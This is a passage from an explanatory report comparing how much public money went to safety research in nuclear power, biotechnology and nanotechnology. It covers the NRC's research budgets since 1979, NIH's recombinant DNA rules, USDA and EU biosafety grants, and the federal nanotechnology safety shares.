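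After years of redesign and delay, LOFT ran its first nuclear test of this kind in December 1978, about five years after the AEC settled its 1973 rule. The emergency water reached the core and cooled it. The cladding stayed well below the legal temperature limit, partly because water returned to the fuel earlier than in the licensing models. Later tests broadly supported the view that those models were pessimistic, as the AEC had intended.

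The results were good news for reactor owners, but LOFT was much smaller than a large power reactor. It produced about 50 megawatts of heat, compared with around 3,000, and its core was only about half as tall. Engineers could not simply scale up its temperatures, so they used the tests to check computer models, then used the models to predict what would happen in a full-sized plant.

LOFT mostly confirmed what the AEC already believed, but it was worth building because the critics had been right that the evidence was missing. The cost of such an experiment counts equally toward a safety share whatever the result.

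### Research money after Three Mile Island

By then, Congress had separated regulation from promotion. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave its licensing work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. The NRC also took on "confirmatory" research, which means independently checking the claims on which it bases licenses and rules. Reactor development went to a separate energy agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy.

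On March 28, 1979, three months after LOFT's first large test, a valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and water slowly leaked out. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and a large part of the core melted. The emergency system could have kept the core cool if they had left it running.

The hearings had mostly been about a different kind of accident, a sudden break in a large pipe, and so were the first nuclear tests at LOFT. A government-sponsored risk study had concluded in 1975 that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger. So the research program had found an important part of the problem before this accident, but the regulator had not yet changed its priorities enough to match.

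The table gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research spending in millions of dollars. The figures to 1985 come from the agency's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) and *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1984/85* (1983). The last three rows are sums of the research lines in its 2027 request.

| Fiscal year | Status of the figure | Research | Whole agency | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
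| 1979 | Actual | 157.4 | 325.8 | 48.3 percent |
| 1980 | Estimate | 204.1 | 423.0 | 48.2 percent |
| 1981 | Request | 228.2 | 468.5 | 48.7 percent |
| 1982 | Actual | 220.3 | 466.5 | 47.2 percent |
| 1983 | Estimate | 209.5 | 475.3 | 44.1 percent |
| 1984 | Request | 199.7 | 466.8 | 42.8 percent |
| 1985 | Estimate | 193.3 | 460.0 | 42.0 percent |
| 2025 | Actual | 69.3 | 983.3 | 7.0 percent |
| 2026 | Enacted | 66.2 | 971.5 | 6.8 percent |
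| 2027 | Request | 54.8 | 892.3 | 6.1 percent |

Fiscal 1979 began in October 1978, so the accident fell almost exactly in the middle of it. That makes the year an imperfect baseline, especially since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved significant resources from other work to the accident in the following months.

Research spending rose quickly afterwards. The 1980 estimate was 47 million dollars, or 30 percent, above the 1979 figure. It assumed that Congress would approve an extra 49 million dollars for the whole NRC, some of it for research. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that had to report to Congress each year on the agency's safety research, reviewed a supplementary request for studies related to the accident in 1979.

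The share, however, hardly moved. Between 1979 and 1982, research spending grew by 40 percent, but spending on reactor regulation grew by 76 percent and on inspection by 73 percent. Looking only at the share would therefore miss the increase in safety research spending that followed the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power. But consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same three years, so much of that increase only kept up with inflation.

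After the Three Mile Island accident, the research topics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed more than the share of research devoted to safety did. The NRC extended its risk assessments to a wider range of accidents, including more severe ones than it had previously studied in depth. Investigators had found that human error was a significant cause of the accident, so the NRC also wanted better control rooms, displays and operator training. At the request of Congress, it planned small experiments on ideas for safer reactor designs. By 1983 it was concentrating its research on severe accidents, on how people and machines interact, and on calculating the probability of failures, while still studying small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island.

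The highest actual figure in the table is 220 million dollars, in 1982. The figure for fiscal 1981 may have been higher, since the agency requested 228 million for research that year. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FY 1983* (1981), a staff presentation, put the agency's total for 1981 at 454 million dollars, about 14 million less than it had requested, so research may not have received the full 228 million.

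### The fall from half the budget to 6 percent

Growth stopped soon after. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had sought authority to spend 501 million dollars in 1982 and 530 million in 1983. It spent 466 million in 1982 and expected to spend 475 million in 1983. Most of the cuts fell on research. Under the plans of January 1983, research funding would fall by 27 million dollars between 1982 and 1985, while the agency's total would fall by only 6 million. Inspection and enforcement would gain 15 million.

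Nunzio Palladino, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told senators in March 1983 that budget cuts had hit research programs hardest, according to the hearing summary (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commissions' budget request for Fiscal Years 1984 and 1985* (1983)). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had accepted one reduction but warned Congress that further cuts would be undesirable. Its *ACRS Comments and Recommendations on the NRC Safety Research Program Budget* later reviewed a research budget of $186 million, nearly $11 million more than the January proposal. For 1986, however, the NRC requested a reduced total budget of $429 million, with the decrease again falling mainly on research and reactor regulation.

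Part of the decline in the NRC's safety share reflects a change in who paid. The NRC's 1984 budget request contained no money for the LOFT facility because an international project had taken it over in fiscal 1983. The NRC kept a seat on the project's management board, and the experiments continued, so not all of the research that disappeared from the NRC's budget was lost.

By the late 1990s, research had weak support inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as well as a weak budget. In 1998 the expert panel completed a review for the commission and found that its staff did not agree that the agency needed research to do its job. The offices that licensed and inspected plants often worked without it. Research had a kind of entitlement to funds, but managers diverted the money to needs they considered more important. The panel thought this could impose pointless burdens on plant owners or,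 worse, leave safety inadequate.

Besides asking for more money, the panel criticized the research office for starting projects without saying what result would count as success or when to stop. It also said that the NRC justified its research with only "qualitative, subjective assessments of risk significance". The agency had spent two decades developing methods to calculate the risk of reactor accidents but still did not use them to choose which research to fund. As in the genome project, the amount of funding was not based on a calculation of the danger.

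The latest figures show a further decline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to cut research by 17 percent in 2027, about twice the cut to the agency as a whole. It says the cut for operating reactors will let it concentrate on high-priority work. For new reactors, the commissioners told staff to narrow the research and move resources to licensing, because companies are expected to submit more applications. The affected projects include computer modeling, microreactors and cyber security.

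Moving money from preparation to licensing makes sense if the preparation is nearly finished, but it is riskier if the new designs still raise questions nobody has tested. The agency expects to review construction permits for seven advanced reactors in 2027, and the emergency cooling dispute showed how awkward it is to look for basic evidence after companies have committed to a design.

Comparing the early and recent percentages exaggerates the fall somewhat. The NRC now puts $285 million of rent, computing and other shared costs in a separate category called corporate support, but in the early 1980s it charged at least some administrative costs to the offices that incurred them. Excluding corporate support and the inspector general, research is about 9 percent of the 2027 total, which is still less than a fifth of its share in 1982.

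The fall in dollars is harder to explain away. Research spending in the 2027 request is a quarter of what it was in 1982, even though prices have more than tripled since then. Some decline was reasonable, because engineers understand water reactors far better than they did in 1979 and no longer need an experiment like LOFT to settle the main question about emergency cooling. Judging how much was reasonable would require comparing the remaining risks with what further research could do about them, and the budgets alone can't show that.

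Even the current research lines are not all hazard research, since the money for operating reactors also supports staff skills in data science and statistical work that federal law requires. But the research share excludes licensing, inspection and rule-writing, which are all safety work. Nearly everything the NRC does is meant to protect people from radiation or secure nuclear material, so a low research share at such a regulator means that it spends its money on other kinds of safety work.

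### From the regulator's share to nuclear power's share

The 1974 reorganization shows how much a safety share can depend on how research is divided among agencies. Suppose a laboratory ran the same cooling experiment, at the same cost, in the last year of the AEC and the first year of the NRC. The safety share would jump without any change in the research, because the experiment would go from a small item in an AEC budget full of reactor development to a large item in the NRC's much smaller budget.

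A share of all federal fission research would avoid this problem. The numerator would be spending on safety studies by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Department of Energy, and the denominator would be the NRC's research spending plus the department's spending on fission. The NRC planned to use the department's data where it could, so leaving out the department's studies would miss real safety research. But this share can't be calculated from the NRC's budgets, which don't give the department's spending on either fission or safety studies.

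A rough check suggests that the 47 percent figure for 1982 is too high for federal fission research, unless safety took up a large part of the Energy Department's own program. If none of the department's work was on safety, it could have spent only 246 million dollars on fission that year for safety's share to be 47 percent. It was then developing the Clinch River breeder in Tennessee and doing other nuclear research, so it probably spent more.

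Public debate in the 1970s followed the same division. The Department of Energy's *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* describes it as centering on the breeder, the safety of commercial plants and the disposal of waste. Calculating the safety share therefore also requires deciding whether to count research on waste. The NRC's research lines include studies of spent fuel and old sites, which protect people but have little to do with reactor accidents. In the 2027 request, operating and new reactors account for $50.7 million of the $54.8 million, so excluding the other work would lower the share only from 6.1 to 5.7 percent.

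Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community, runs a research program that covers fusion, fission and the nuclear work of the EU's own laboratories. Its fission research concentrates on reactor safety, waste and radiation protection. Member countries disagree about whether to build reactors, but those that oppose nuclear power are still close to other countries' plants and so have reason to pay for safety research. Safety can make up most of the public fission research in such a program because public money funds little other fission work.

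The purpose of Euratom's fission research is mostly safety, but safety is not necessarily the largest part of the whole program. Fusion research is mainly an attempt to develop a new source of energy, and counting it would lower the safety share considerably. The EU laboratories are harder to classify because they study reactor safety but also help verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Any percentage for Euratom would need an explanation of how fusion and the laboratories were counted. Without separate amounts for fusion, fission safety and the laboratories, safety's share cannot be measured.

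Private spending is the largest uncertainty. Reactor manufacturers run tests to support their license applications, and American utilities pay for joint studies through the Electric Power Research Institute. Much of this work serves both safety and profit. For example, a study of cracks in steam generator tubes can prevent both a radioactive leak and a costly shutdown, so an accountant could classify all, half, or none of it as safety research.

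Some of the rest is compliance spending, which isn't research under the OECD's rule. This includes routine pipe analyses for the NRC and most plant evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities created after Three Mile Island to raise industry standards.

Analysts could also count the same money twice. In 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expected to collect 13 million dollars in license fees and similar charges, less than 3 percent of its budget, so taxpayers covered nearly all of its research. For 2027 the NRC plans to recover 756 million dollars, or 85 percent of its budget, from the companies it regulates. Those companies' annual fees now fund much of its research, although the fees don't cover some work on advanced reactors. If utilities include these fees in the safety spending they report, adding that spending to the NRC's research budget would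 count the fees twice.

The NRC's accounts therefore give a usable figure for public confirmatory research, but they can't be used to estimate a total for the industry. They also can't be used to test the Centre for Future Generations' claim that spending on safety in nuclear power often exceeds spending on performance. Testing that claim would require companies to report their safety research separately from routine compliance and to explain how they divided spending on projects that served both safety and output.

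## How much did biotechnology programs spend on biosafety research?

The US Department of Agriculture must spend at least 2 percent of its biotechnology research money on risk research, and in 2026 it is offering about $5 million in grants for this. From 2008 to 2014, about 0.2 percent of US government funding for synthetic biology, a newer field that designs and builds genetic material, went to risk research. The European Union spent about 200 million euros from 2001 to 2010 on safety research on genetically modified organisms, though some of that went to developing products. The US National Institutes of Health funded biosafety experiments in the 1970s, when gene splicing was new, but their effect on the rules is easier to trace than their cost.

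Biosafety researchers study whether an organism could cause disease, spread in the wild or pass new genes to other species, and how to contain it.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar rules

In a typical recombinant DNA experiment, scientists cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA with an enzyme, inserted a piece of DNA from another species, and put the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copied the foreign DNA every time it divided. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut.

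That choice of host caused much of the early worry. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that in 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford proposed inserting genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*. Nobody knew what would happen if bacteria carrying such genes escaped and settled in people's intestines. In 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until the hazards had been better assessed. In February 1975, about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and recommended going ahead with most of the research under safeguards.

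In the summer of 1976, NIH turned the recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, describes the rules in his 1983 history, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Each kind of experiment had a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. At the stricter biological levels, scientists had to use weakened *E. coli* that would probably die outside the laboratory, for example because it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature or because sunlight killed it.

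It was hard to find out whether these precautions were excessive, because a direct test meant making the organisms people feared, and the rules restricted or banned many such experiments. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, later wrote that the Asilomar scheme "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

NIH therefore decided to run some of the most worrying experiments itself, in its most secure laboratories. Time's *Doomsday* described one of these laboratories, a sealed white trailer behind barbed wire on NIH's grounds in Maryland, where scientists were about to begin "worst case" tests with animal tumor viruses. NIH was also converting some abandoned germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick.

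The best-known test used polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice. NIH scientists put the virus's DNA into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice, by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected with polyoma. Because mice catch the virus very easily, even a small release of working viral genes from the bacteria should have caused a detectable infection. But the result applied directly only to one virus and a few laboratory strains.

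The experiments were only part of the reason NIH loosened its rules. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH proposed looser rules that September and adopted a revised version in December 1978, after two rounds of public comment. This version lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. NIH then revised the rules about every three months, generally loosening them further.

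NIH first proposed a formal program for assessing the risks in April 1979, four months after the major revision, and settled the final plan in September. Talbot credits NIH's risk experiments with part of the scientific support for the changes. The rest came from expert judgment and experience, since by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms without anyone demonstrating a hazard. That experience was useful safety evidence, but it came from ordinary research, so it would not appear in any safety budget.

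Talbot doesn't say what the risk experiments cost. Calculating a safety share would also require NIH's total spending on recombinant DNA research and a decision about how to classify laboratory buildings. Spending on a P4 laboratory counts as hazard research when scientists use the laboratory to test whether bacteria can infect mice, but as compliance when the rules require it for an experiment on something else.

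The precautions also took time. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee for the research, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the precautions probably delayed the science by two or three years at most. He considers the delay at least partly justified, because in 1975 nobody could estimate the harm with any confidence. By the early 1980s, some of the organizers of Asilomar wanted to abolish the committee and make the rules voluntary.

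A few experiments and meetings could change so much because the questions were narrow and scientists could test them, such as whether a bacterium survived outside the laboratory or infected a mouse. Berg attributed Asilomar's success to this focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. Blue and Hogan side with critics who see the same focus as the main fault, because it excluded commercial, ethical and social questions, and most of the public, from the discussion. The controversy over genetically modified foods in the 1990s partly supports the critics, since scientists' assurances about containment did little to settle it.

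### An early attempt to count risk research

By the mid-1980s, several US agencies were funding biotechnology, and a House subcommittee wanted to know how much of the money went to assessing risks. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1986) describes the difficulties auditors had when they tried to find out for fiscal 1985.

The denominator, total spending on biotechnology research, was hard to measure because each agency defined biotechnology differently. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted only $1.5 million, all for research on using engineered microbes outdoors. NIH counted $639 million for research directly related to the new techniques, plus $1.21 billion for underlying science. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, included parts of chemistry and engineering. GAO warned against adding or comparing the agencies' figures.

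For the numerator, GAO applied the same test to every agency. It counted a project as direct risk assessment if the project was meant to answer a question that risk assessors ask, or to develop methods for answering such questions.

| Agency | Direct risk assessment projects | Biotechnology projects examined | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 19 | 19 | 100 percent |
| Food and Drug Administration | at most 6 | 30 | at most 20 percent |
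| USDA, Agricultural Research Service | 4 to 27 | about 150 | 3 to 18 percent |
| USDA, Cooperative State Research Service | at most 22 | about 138 | at most 16 percent |
| NSF | 8 to 225 | 1,773 | 0.5 to 13 percent |

These are shares of projects, which can differ greatly from shares of spending. The Food and Drug Administration's six projects were a fifth of its total but accounted for less than 4 percent of its reported biotechnology spending. The agency's officials also objected that all their research served to assess the risks of products. They had checked many biotechnology products with older laboratory methods, and the list omitted this work because it did not use biotechnology.

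GAO did not classify most of NIH's projects because the institutes' data were too inconsistent. NIH was by far the largest funder in the survey, so the survey does not give a meaningful government-wide share for biosafety research in 1985.

### The agriculture department's set-aside

The Department of Agriculture's grants for research on the risks of biotechnology date from the 1990 farm law, in which Congress left the definition of biotechnology to the Secretary of Agriculture. The current statute, *Biotechnology risk assessment research* in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary to withhold "at least 2 percent" of the department's outlays for biotechnology research, "as defined and determined by the Secretary", and to spend it on these grants.

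Officials therefore first decide which projects count as biotechnology, then add up the spending on those projects and take at least 2 percent of it. According to a USDA web page archived in 2009, the Agricultural Research Service, the Forest Service and the predecessor of today's National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) each contributed at least 2 percent of its own biotechnology research spending.

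A Secretary could cut the grants without going below 2 percent by adopting a narrower definition. The genome institute's set-aside is harder to shrink this way because it is a percentage of the institute's budget, rather than of spending on a subject that someone has to define.

In an audit before the law existed, GAO counted 778 USDA biotechnology projects with $40.5 million in funding, combining some agencies' spending for fiscal 1984 with another's plans for 1985. The 2 percent formula would have produced roughly $810,000 from that total, slightly more than the largest single grant the program now makes.

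The program has since grown to about $5 million a year. In October 2017 it awarded nearly $5.4 million in 13 grants, according to Lab Manager's *NIFA Biotechnology Grants Put Science at Center of Food Safety Policy* (2017). For fiscal 2024, NIFA expected to have $5.5 million. The money went to eight research projects and three conferences, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *NIFA Announces $5.3 Million Investment in Biotechnology Risk Assessment Research* (2024).

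The program has about $5 million for fiscal 2026, according to NIFA's call for proposals, *Biotechnology Risk Assessment Research Grants Program*, which closed on July 13. NIFA expects to make seven awards of up to $650,000 each for research or $50,000 for a workshop. Consumer prices have risen by roughly a third since 2017, so the program can fund well over a quarter less research than it could then.

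If the department withholds exactly the legal minimum of 2 percent, $5 million in grants implies that it spends about $250 million a year on what it calls biotechnology research. If it withholds more, the total is smaller. The size of the grants alone can't show whether the department is meeting the minimum, because that depends on the total and on what counts as biotechnology research.

The money pays mainly for ecological research that regulators can use. Regulators reviewing an engineered organism need to know whether it poses a hazard, how likely and how bad the harm would be, and whether the hazard is greater than any an unmodified organism might pose. A grant might pay for measuring how often an engineered crop crosses with a weedy relative, or how long its seeds survive in the soil after a field trial. Researchers can also propose ways to limit harm, such as safeguards on gene drives,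 which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. NIFA prefers exploratory work to studies in well-developed fields.

Nearly all of this money funds hazard research for a specific user, so it can be counted as safety spending with less ambiguity than is typical of other programs. The grants focus narrowly on ecological effects, so a study of whether a modified food causes allergies would not fit well, even though the research spending that determines the size of the grants may include work on food.

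The 2026 call also asks applicants to fit the department's general research priorities, which are farm profitability, new markets, invasive species, soil health and nutrition. Studies of how engineered organisms spread could fit under invasive species, but the list doesn't mention the safety of these organisms. The set-aside has protected a small amount of funding for more than three decades. According to NIFA, the program funds about a third of applications, so researchers are evidently proposing more work than it can pay for.

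### European research on modified organisms

The European Union spent far more on biosafety research, in large part because of public opposition. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) covers 50 projects from 2001 to 2010, which involved more than 400 research groups and received about 200 million euros in EU grants. In the introduction, officials write that many of the projects addressed scientific unknowns and, "more importantly, public concerns" about the environment, food safety and keeping modified crops separate from others.

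An earlier volume had covered 81 projects over the previous 15 years. Biofortified's *15 years, 81 projects, 400 teams and €70 million all about GMOs* (2010), a blog post about that volume, gives 70 million euros for the 81 projects. Adding the later 200 million makes 270 million, but the Commission puts its total spending on GMO safety research since 1982 at more than 300 million. Some of the difference may come from projects that predate the period covered by the first volume, or from rounding.

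A bigger problem is that the Commission's count includes projects that do not look like safety research. Nine of the 50 are in a chapter on biomaterials, biofuels and emerging technologies, including projects to improve poplar trees for energy, produce rubber in Europe and grow vaccines in plants. A project in the chapter on environmental impacts aimed to develop wheat that uses nitrogen more efficiently. The volume also includes several projects on public communication and a survey of European attitudes to biotechnology, which are closer to ELSI research or public relations than to hazard research.

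The Commission argues in its defence that recent product-development projects include safety assessments. That may be true, but only the cost of those assessments should count toward the biosafety share. If the nine projects in the biomaterials chapter each cost the average amount, they account for about 36 million of the 200 million euros.

Many of the other projects were clearly hazard research. Scientists studied whether crops that make their own insecticide harm pollinators and other insects that are not pests, and whether genes from modified food can move into gut bacteria. Other teams developed ways to test modified foods for unintended changes or to detect modified foods in a shipment.

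The Commission's officials concluded from more than 130 projects over 25 years that GMOs are "not per se more risky" than conventionally bred plants. This means that moving a gene in a laboratory does not in itself make a plant dangerous, though a particular modified plant could still be harmful, just as a conventionally bred one could. The conclusion supports judging each product by its traits, but it doesn't replace tests on new crops.

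Calculating a safety share from the 200 million euros requires the EU's total spending on biotechnology research over the same decade. The 50 projects are mostly about crops and food, so it would be fairer to divide by spending on agricultural biotechnology and leave out medical biotechnology, which would give a higher share. Many member states also ran their own research on GMO safety, so the EU grants understate what European governments spent in total.

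### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biologists make genetic code that doesn't exist in nature, or redesign organisms by doing more than moving a single gene. The US government had no total for its spending on the field, so the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, compiled one by searching grant databases for the words "synthetic biology" and asking officials.

The Wilson Center's *Trends in Synthetic Biology Research Funding in the United States and Europe* (2010), the first count, put US funding since 2005 at about $430 million, of which about 4 percent went to research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The researchers also looked for, but did not find, studies of what might happen if a synthetic organism escaped from a laboratory, or if a company grew one in open ponds to make fuel. European governments had committed about $160 million to the field, of which about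 2 percent went to research on its implications.

The Wilson Center's *U.S. Trends in Synthetic Biology Research Funding* (2015), the second count, put total funding from 2008 to 2014 at about $820 million. It lists four risk projects, all funded by NSF, worth $1.8 million. Research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) received about $8 million, or 1 percent of the total.

Most of the apparent three-quarters fall in the ELSI research share over five years comes from how the Wilson Center counted Department of Energy spending. The 2010 count included half the budgets of two large genomics programs at the department and $15 million that one of them had listed for ELSI research. The later count used a much smaller department program as its main measure, and its ELSI total was $8 million, so it cannot have included the earlier $15 million. Without the Department of Energy, the ELSI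 share in the 2010 count was already about 1 percent.

| Count | Numerator | Denominator | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 report, all agencies | ELSI research: $16 million | $430 million | 3.7 percent |
| 2010 report, without the Department of Energy | ELSI research: $1 million | $90 million | 1.1 percent |
| 2015 report, all agencies | ELSI research: $8 million | $820 million | 1.0 percent |
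| 2015 report, all agencies | Risk research: $1.8 million | $820 million | 0.2 percent |
| 2015 report, without estimated defense spending | Risk research: $1.8 million | $619 million | 0.3 percent |

The ELSI figure in the later report is a high estimate. Eight of the 23 projects, worth about $3 million, were only partly about synthetic biology or its social effects, and many of those just mentioned ethics training for graduate students. The ELSI total also starts in 2006, while the spending in the denominator starts in 2008.

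The last row of the table leaves out about $200 million from parts of the Defense Department that do not publish spending by project. The Wilson Center assumed that half of the relevant programs' budgets went to synthetic biology and advised readers to treat the result as a sign of activity, not as actual spending.

The risk figure is probably too low. Two papers published in 2015 described engineered bacteria that can survive only on artificial ingredients, which would keep them from spreading if they escaped. The Department of Energy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, partly funded this risk research. The Wilson Center could not tell how much those agencies had spent on it, so it left that spending out. Counting all of one $3 million Department of Energy grant as risk research would raise the share to 0.6 percent, and other uncounted projects could raise it further.

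The search terms could also have missed relevant studies. A biologist who tested whether an engineered alga could survive in a lake might not have used the phrase "synthetic biology". USDA's current risk grants cover organisms made with synthetic genes, but many of the grantees would probably call their work genetic engineering.

The share was so low partly because the rest of the field grew quickly. DARPA had no recorded spending on synthetic biology in the first count, but it spent more than $100 million in 2014, nearly 60 percent of the US total excluding other Defense Department spending. No rule required risk research to grow with the field. If the agriculture department's 2 percent minimum had applied to the whole $820 million, risk research would have received $16.4 million, about nine times what the Wilson Center could find.

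A Wilson Center review of its own work (2016) called this spending far below what the genome and nanotechnology programs had devoted to similar research. The comparison with the genome program is loose, because its 5 percent was a share of a narrower budget and did not pay for hazard research. But the gap between 1 percent and 5 percent for ELSI research is too wide for the difference in budgets to explain. One plausible reason, given in the 2015 report, is that the genome and nanotechnology programs each had a body to coordinate spending across agencies, and synthetic biology did not.

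### Counting laboratory biosafety research

These figures are a poor guide to spending on laboratory biosafety. The agriculture grants deal mainly with organisms in fields, forests and water, and the Wilson Center counted only projects that used the term synthetic biology. Neither count would include a study of how often laboratory workers catch unmodified germs, even though such a study could prevent more infections than many studies of modified organisms.

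Most of a laboratory's biosafety spending goes to compliance, including filtered air, sealed cabinets, staff training and the local committees that NIH's rules have required since the 1970s. Under the OECD's rule, an experiment to find out how much a safety cabinet leaks when a worker moves too quickly would count as research, but the cabinet's yearly inspection would not.

Spending on experiments with dangerous microbes would be a better denominator than spending on all biomedical research, since accidents in those experiments would be the most serious. Most biomedical research involves no dangerous microbes, so dividing by all of it would produce a tiny share. In its 1986 report, GAO found that agencies often mixed biotechnology research with other activities in their budgets. If they treat work on dangerous microbes the same way, an analyst would have to read individual project descriptions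 to separate it.

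## How much of nanotechnology research went to health and environmental safety?

In fiscal 2024, US agencies put 2.4 percent of their nanotechnology research money into a category called "responsible development". The President's 2026 budget would lower that to 1.1 percent. In 2010, agencies reported a share of about 5 percent for research on environmental, health and safety (EHS) risks. These figures depend on how agencies classify their own projects. For 2006, which outsiders checked closely, counts ranged from 1 to 5 percent.

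### How agencies add up the budget

The National Nanotechnology Initiative has coordinated federal nanotechnology research since 2001. It has no money of its own, so its budget is the sum of what the agencies report. For 2024 that sum was $2.25 billion, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

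Agencies also sort the money into five categories: foundational research, applications, research infrastructure, education, and responsible development. How much an agency spends on responsible development depends largely on its mission. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies workplace hazards, put all of its $10.5 million into that category in 2024. The Department of Energy put in none of its $470 million. NIH reported the most, $19.1 million, but that was 2.5 percent of its nanotechnology research money.

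The safety share also depends on which spending is included in the total. The council's chart of past funding leaves out $2.9 billion in supplemental money for the government's biomedical emergency agency in 2020. That is more than the whole initiative spent in 2024, so including it would cut the safety share for 2020 by more than half.

### What the 2026 budget would cut

Under the 2026 request, the initiative's total budget would fall by 36 percent from its 2024 level, and funding for responsible development would fall by 71 percent, from $53.9 million to $15.5 million. If responsible development kept its 2.4 percent share of the smaller budget, it would receive about $35 million. So about half of its cut would come from the smaller total budget and half from its lower share.

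Four agencies that still had responsible development money in 2025 would have none:

- NIOSH, which had $8 million and would lose its entire nanotechnology budget
- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had $2.6 million
- the agriculture department's grants institute, which had $1 million
- the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, which had $0.5 million

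The Consumer Product Safety Commission's spending had already dropped from about $50,000 in 2024 to zero in 2025. NIH would keep $8.2 million, the National Science Foundation (NSF) $3.2 million, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $2.8 million and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) $1.3 million. Meanwhile, the Department of War's nanotechnology research would grow to $394 million.

These are the amounts the President proposed in May 2025. The supplement came out in April 2026, halfway through the fiscal year, but its tables give only proposed amounts for 2026. Congress funds each agency separately and does not vote on a total for responsible development, so the actual share will depend on what the agencies later report.

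### Earlier shares and changing categories

The safety category has changed several times. From 2001 to 2004, agencies sorted their research into nine "grand challenges", one of which covered ways to improve the environment with nanotechnology. In fiscal 2005 they switched to seven program areas. Risk research shared one of these, "societal dimensions", with education and research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), though agencies reported risk research separately. In December 2007 the initiative formally split that area in two. The initiative now has five categories. One of them, "responsible development", is broader than EHS and can also include ethical and social research.

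The table shows figures for selected years, in millions of dollars. The 2005 figures are approximate because they are calculated from growth rates that GAO reported. The 2008 and 2009 figures come from the House Committee on Science and Technology's briefing paper for a 2008 hearing, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008). The 2010 figures come from a later GAO review.

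| Fiscal year | Status | Category | Safety research | Whole initiative | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Reported | EHS | about 35 | about 1,200 | about 3 percent |
| 2006 | Reported | EHS | 37.7 | about 1,300 | 2.9 percent |
| 2008 | Estimate | EHS | about 59 | about 1,490 | 3.9 percent |
| 2009 | Request | EHS | 76.4 | 1,527.0 | 5.0 percent |
| 2010 | Reported | EHS | about 90 | about 1,800 | about 5 percent |
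| 2024 | Actual | Responsible development | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4 percent |
| 2025 | Estimate | Responsible development | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3 percent |
| 2026 | Request | Responsible development | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1 percent |

The share depends heavily on which categories are counted. In 2006, education and ELSI research received $35.7 million, almost as much as EHS research. Counting everything under societal dimensions, rather than EHS research alone, would raise that year's share from 2.9 to about 5.6 percent.

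Some of the growth before 2010 may have been existing research moved into the EHS category. About two-thirds of the increase planned for 2009 came from NIST, whose EHS research was due to jump from $0.8 million to $12.8 million in one year. GAO had found that NIST was already doing measurement research useful for judging risks but was reporting it in a different category.

The later fall is clearer, because spending on the safety category dropped by 40 percent between 2010 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation, even though the category had become broader. Prices rose by more than 40 percent over the same period, so spending in 2024 bought less than half as much research as in 2010.

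### The dispute over the 2006 figure

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up in 2005, was the first to seriously challenge the official numbers. Its chief science adviser, Andrew Maynard, had spent five years developing nanotechnology safety research at NIOSH and had co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's risks.

The project's inventory of risk research, published in late 2005, found 161 federal projects related to risk, according to Environmental Protection's *New Inventory Of Research Into Nanotechnology's Health, Environmental Effects* (2005). Only two, worth $200,000 together, were highly relevant to long-term exposures that might cause disease. By the following summer, UPI's *Nano World* (2006) reported a government estimate of nearly $40 million a year for risk research, while Maynard thought as little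 as $11 million was highly relevant to safety.

Members of Congress were also losing patience. In September 2006 the government's working group gave the House science committee a list of research needs without saying which mattered most. Representative Bart Gordon called the list "a very juvenile piece of work" (Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research takes slow step forward*, 2007). A group of senators complained that they could not tell how much money was going to risk research and asked GAO to find out (Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI*).

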